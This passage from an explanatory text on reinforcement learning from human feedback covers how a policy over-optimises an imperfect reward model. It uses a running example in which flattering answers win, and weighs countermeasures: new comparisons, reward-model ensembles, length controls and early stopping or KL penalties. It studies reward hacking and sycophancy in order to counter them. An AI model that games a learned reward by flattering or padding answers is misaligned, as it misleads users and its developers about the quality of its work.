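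The main drawback of collecting new comparisons is the human time it takes, since people have to judge answers again whenever the policy changes. And if annotators themselves prefer flattering answers, new comparisons will reinforce the reward model's error of favouring them.

### Ensembles

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust answers whose scores differ widely between them. Suppose three models add 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 to an answer's score for each unit of flattery. These weights average 0.5, so averaging the scores changes nothing. If the developer instead uses the lowest score for each answer, D gets 1.79 + 0.5 = 2.29 and ranks below A, B and C. This is a simple form of the pessimistic rule for uncertain weights.

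Taking the lowest score works here only because one of the three models gave flattery nearly the right weight. Reward models trained on the same comparisons, from the same base model, are likely to share mistakes. If all three had given flattery a weight of 0.5, the lowest score would still have favoured D. *PIRA* (2025) says that ensembles provide partial robustness, but that many methods of this kind are complex and difficult to apply.

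Three reward models also take about three times as much computation to train and run as one. Averaging the parameters of several networks into one, as the WARM method does, avoids the extra computation when scoring answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists it among the main countermeasures, with uncertainty estimates and retraining. Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles may also help because several reward models are less likely than one to give all of a policy's answers nearly the same score.

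### Controls for length and style

When developers know which feature the policy exploits, they can remove it from the reward. If the policy exploits length, they can subtract a penalty for each extra word. ODIN separates out the part of the learned reward that correlates with length and trains the policy only on the rest. In the running example, an engineer who could measure flattery would set its weight to zero. The best policy at β = 0.1 would then give C 97% of the time and earn a true reward of 3.57.

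Controlling for one feature does not prevent over-optimisation through others. If the engineer corrected for length but not flattery, D would still win. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found this in practice. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not reduce over-optimisation in the experiments and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference, relied more on simple features such as length.

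The exploited feature may also be partly desirable. An answer can be long because it is complete, and a correction that removes all credit for length will penalise completeness too.

### Early stopping

The developer can stop training before the remaining error in the learned reward does much harm. A KL penalty has a similar effect to stopping early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a stronger penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. According to Lambert, the KL penalty is still the most popular such safeguard in 2026, while many alternatives have disappeared after one generation of models.

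*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits how far a wrong reward can move the policy but doesn't correct the reward. The paper also cites large training runs that succeeded without the penalty. One of them rewarded reasoning with fixed rules, which give a policy less to exploit than a learned reward does.

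In the running example, stopping at the best possible point, near β = 0.57, raises the true reward from 3.04 to 3.14. Always giving C would raise it to 3.58, so early stopping achieves less than a fifth of the available improvement. *PIRA* similarly argues that constraints on the policy in general often leave much of a model's potential unused.

The developer also has to decide when to stop training, and can't use the learned reward for this because it rises throughout. A fixed KL limit from an earlier project may not transfer, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, and the right limit depends on the reward model's size and data. The most direct way to choose a stopping point is to save copies of the policy during training, have the held-out judge compare them, and keep the preferred one.
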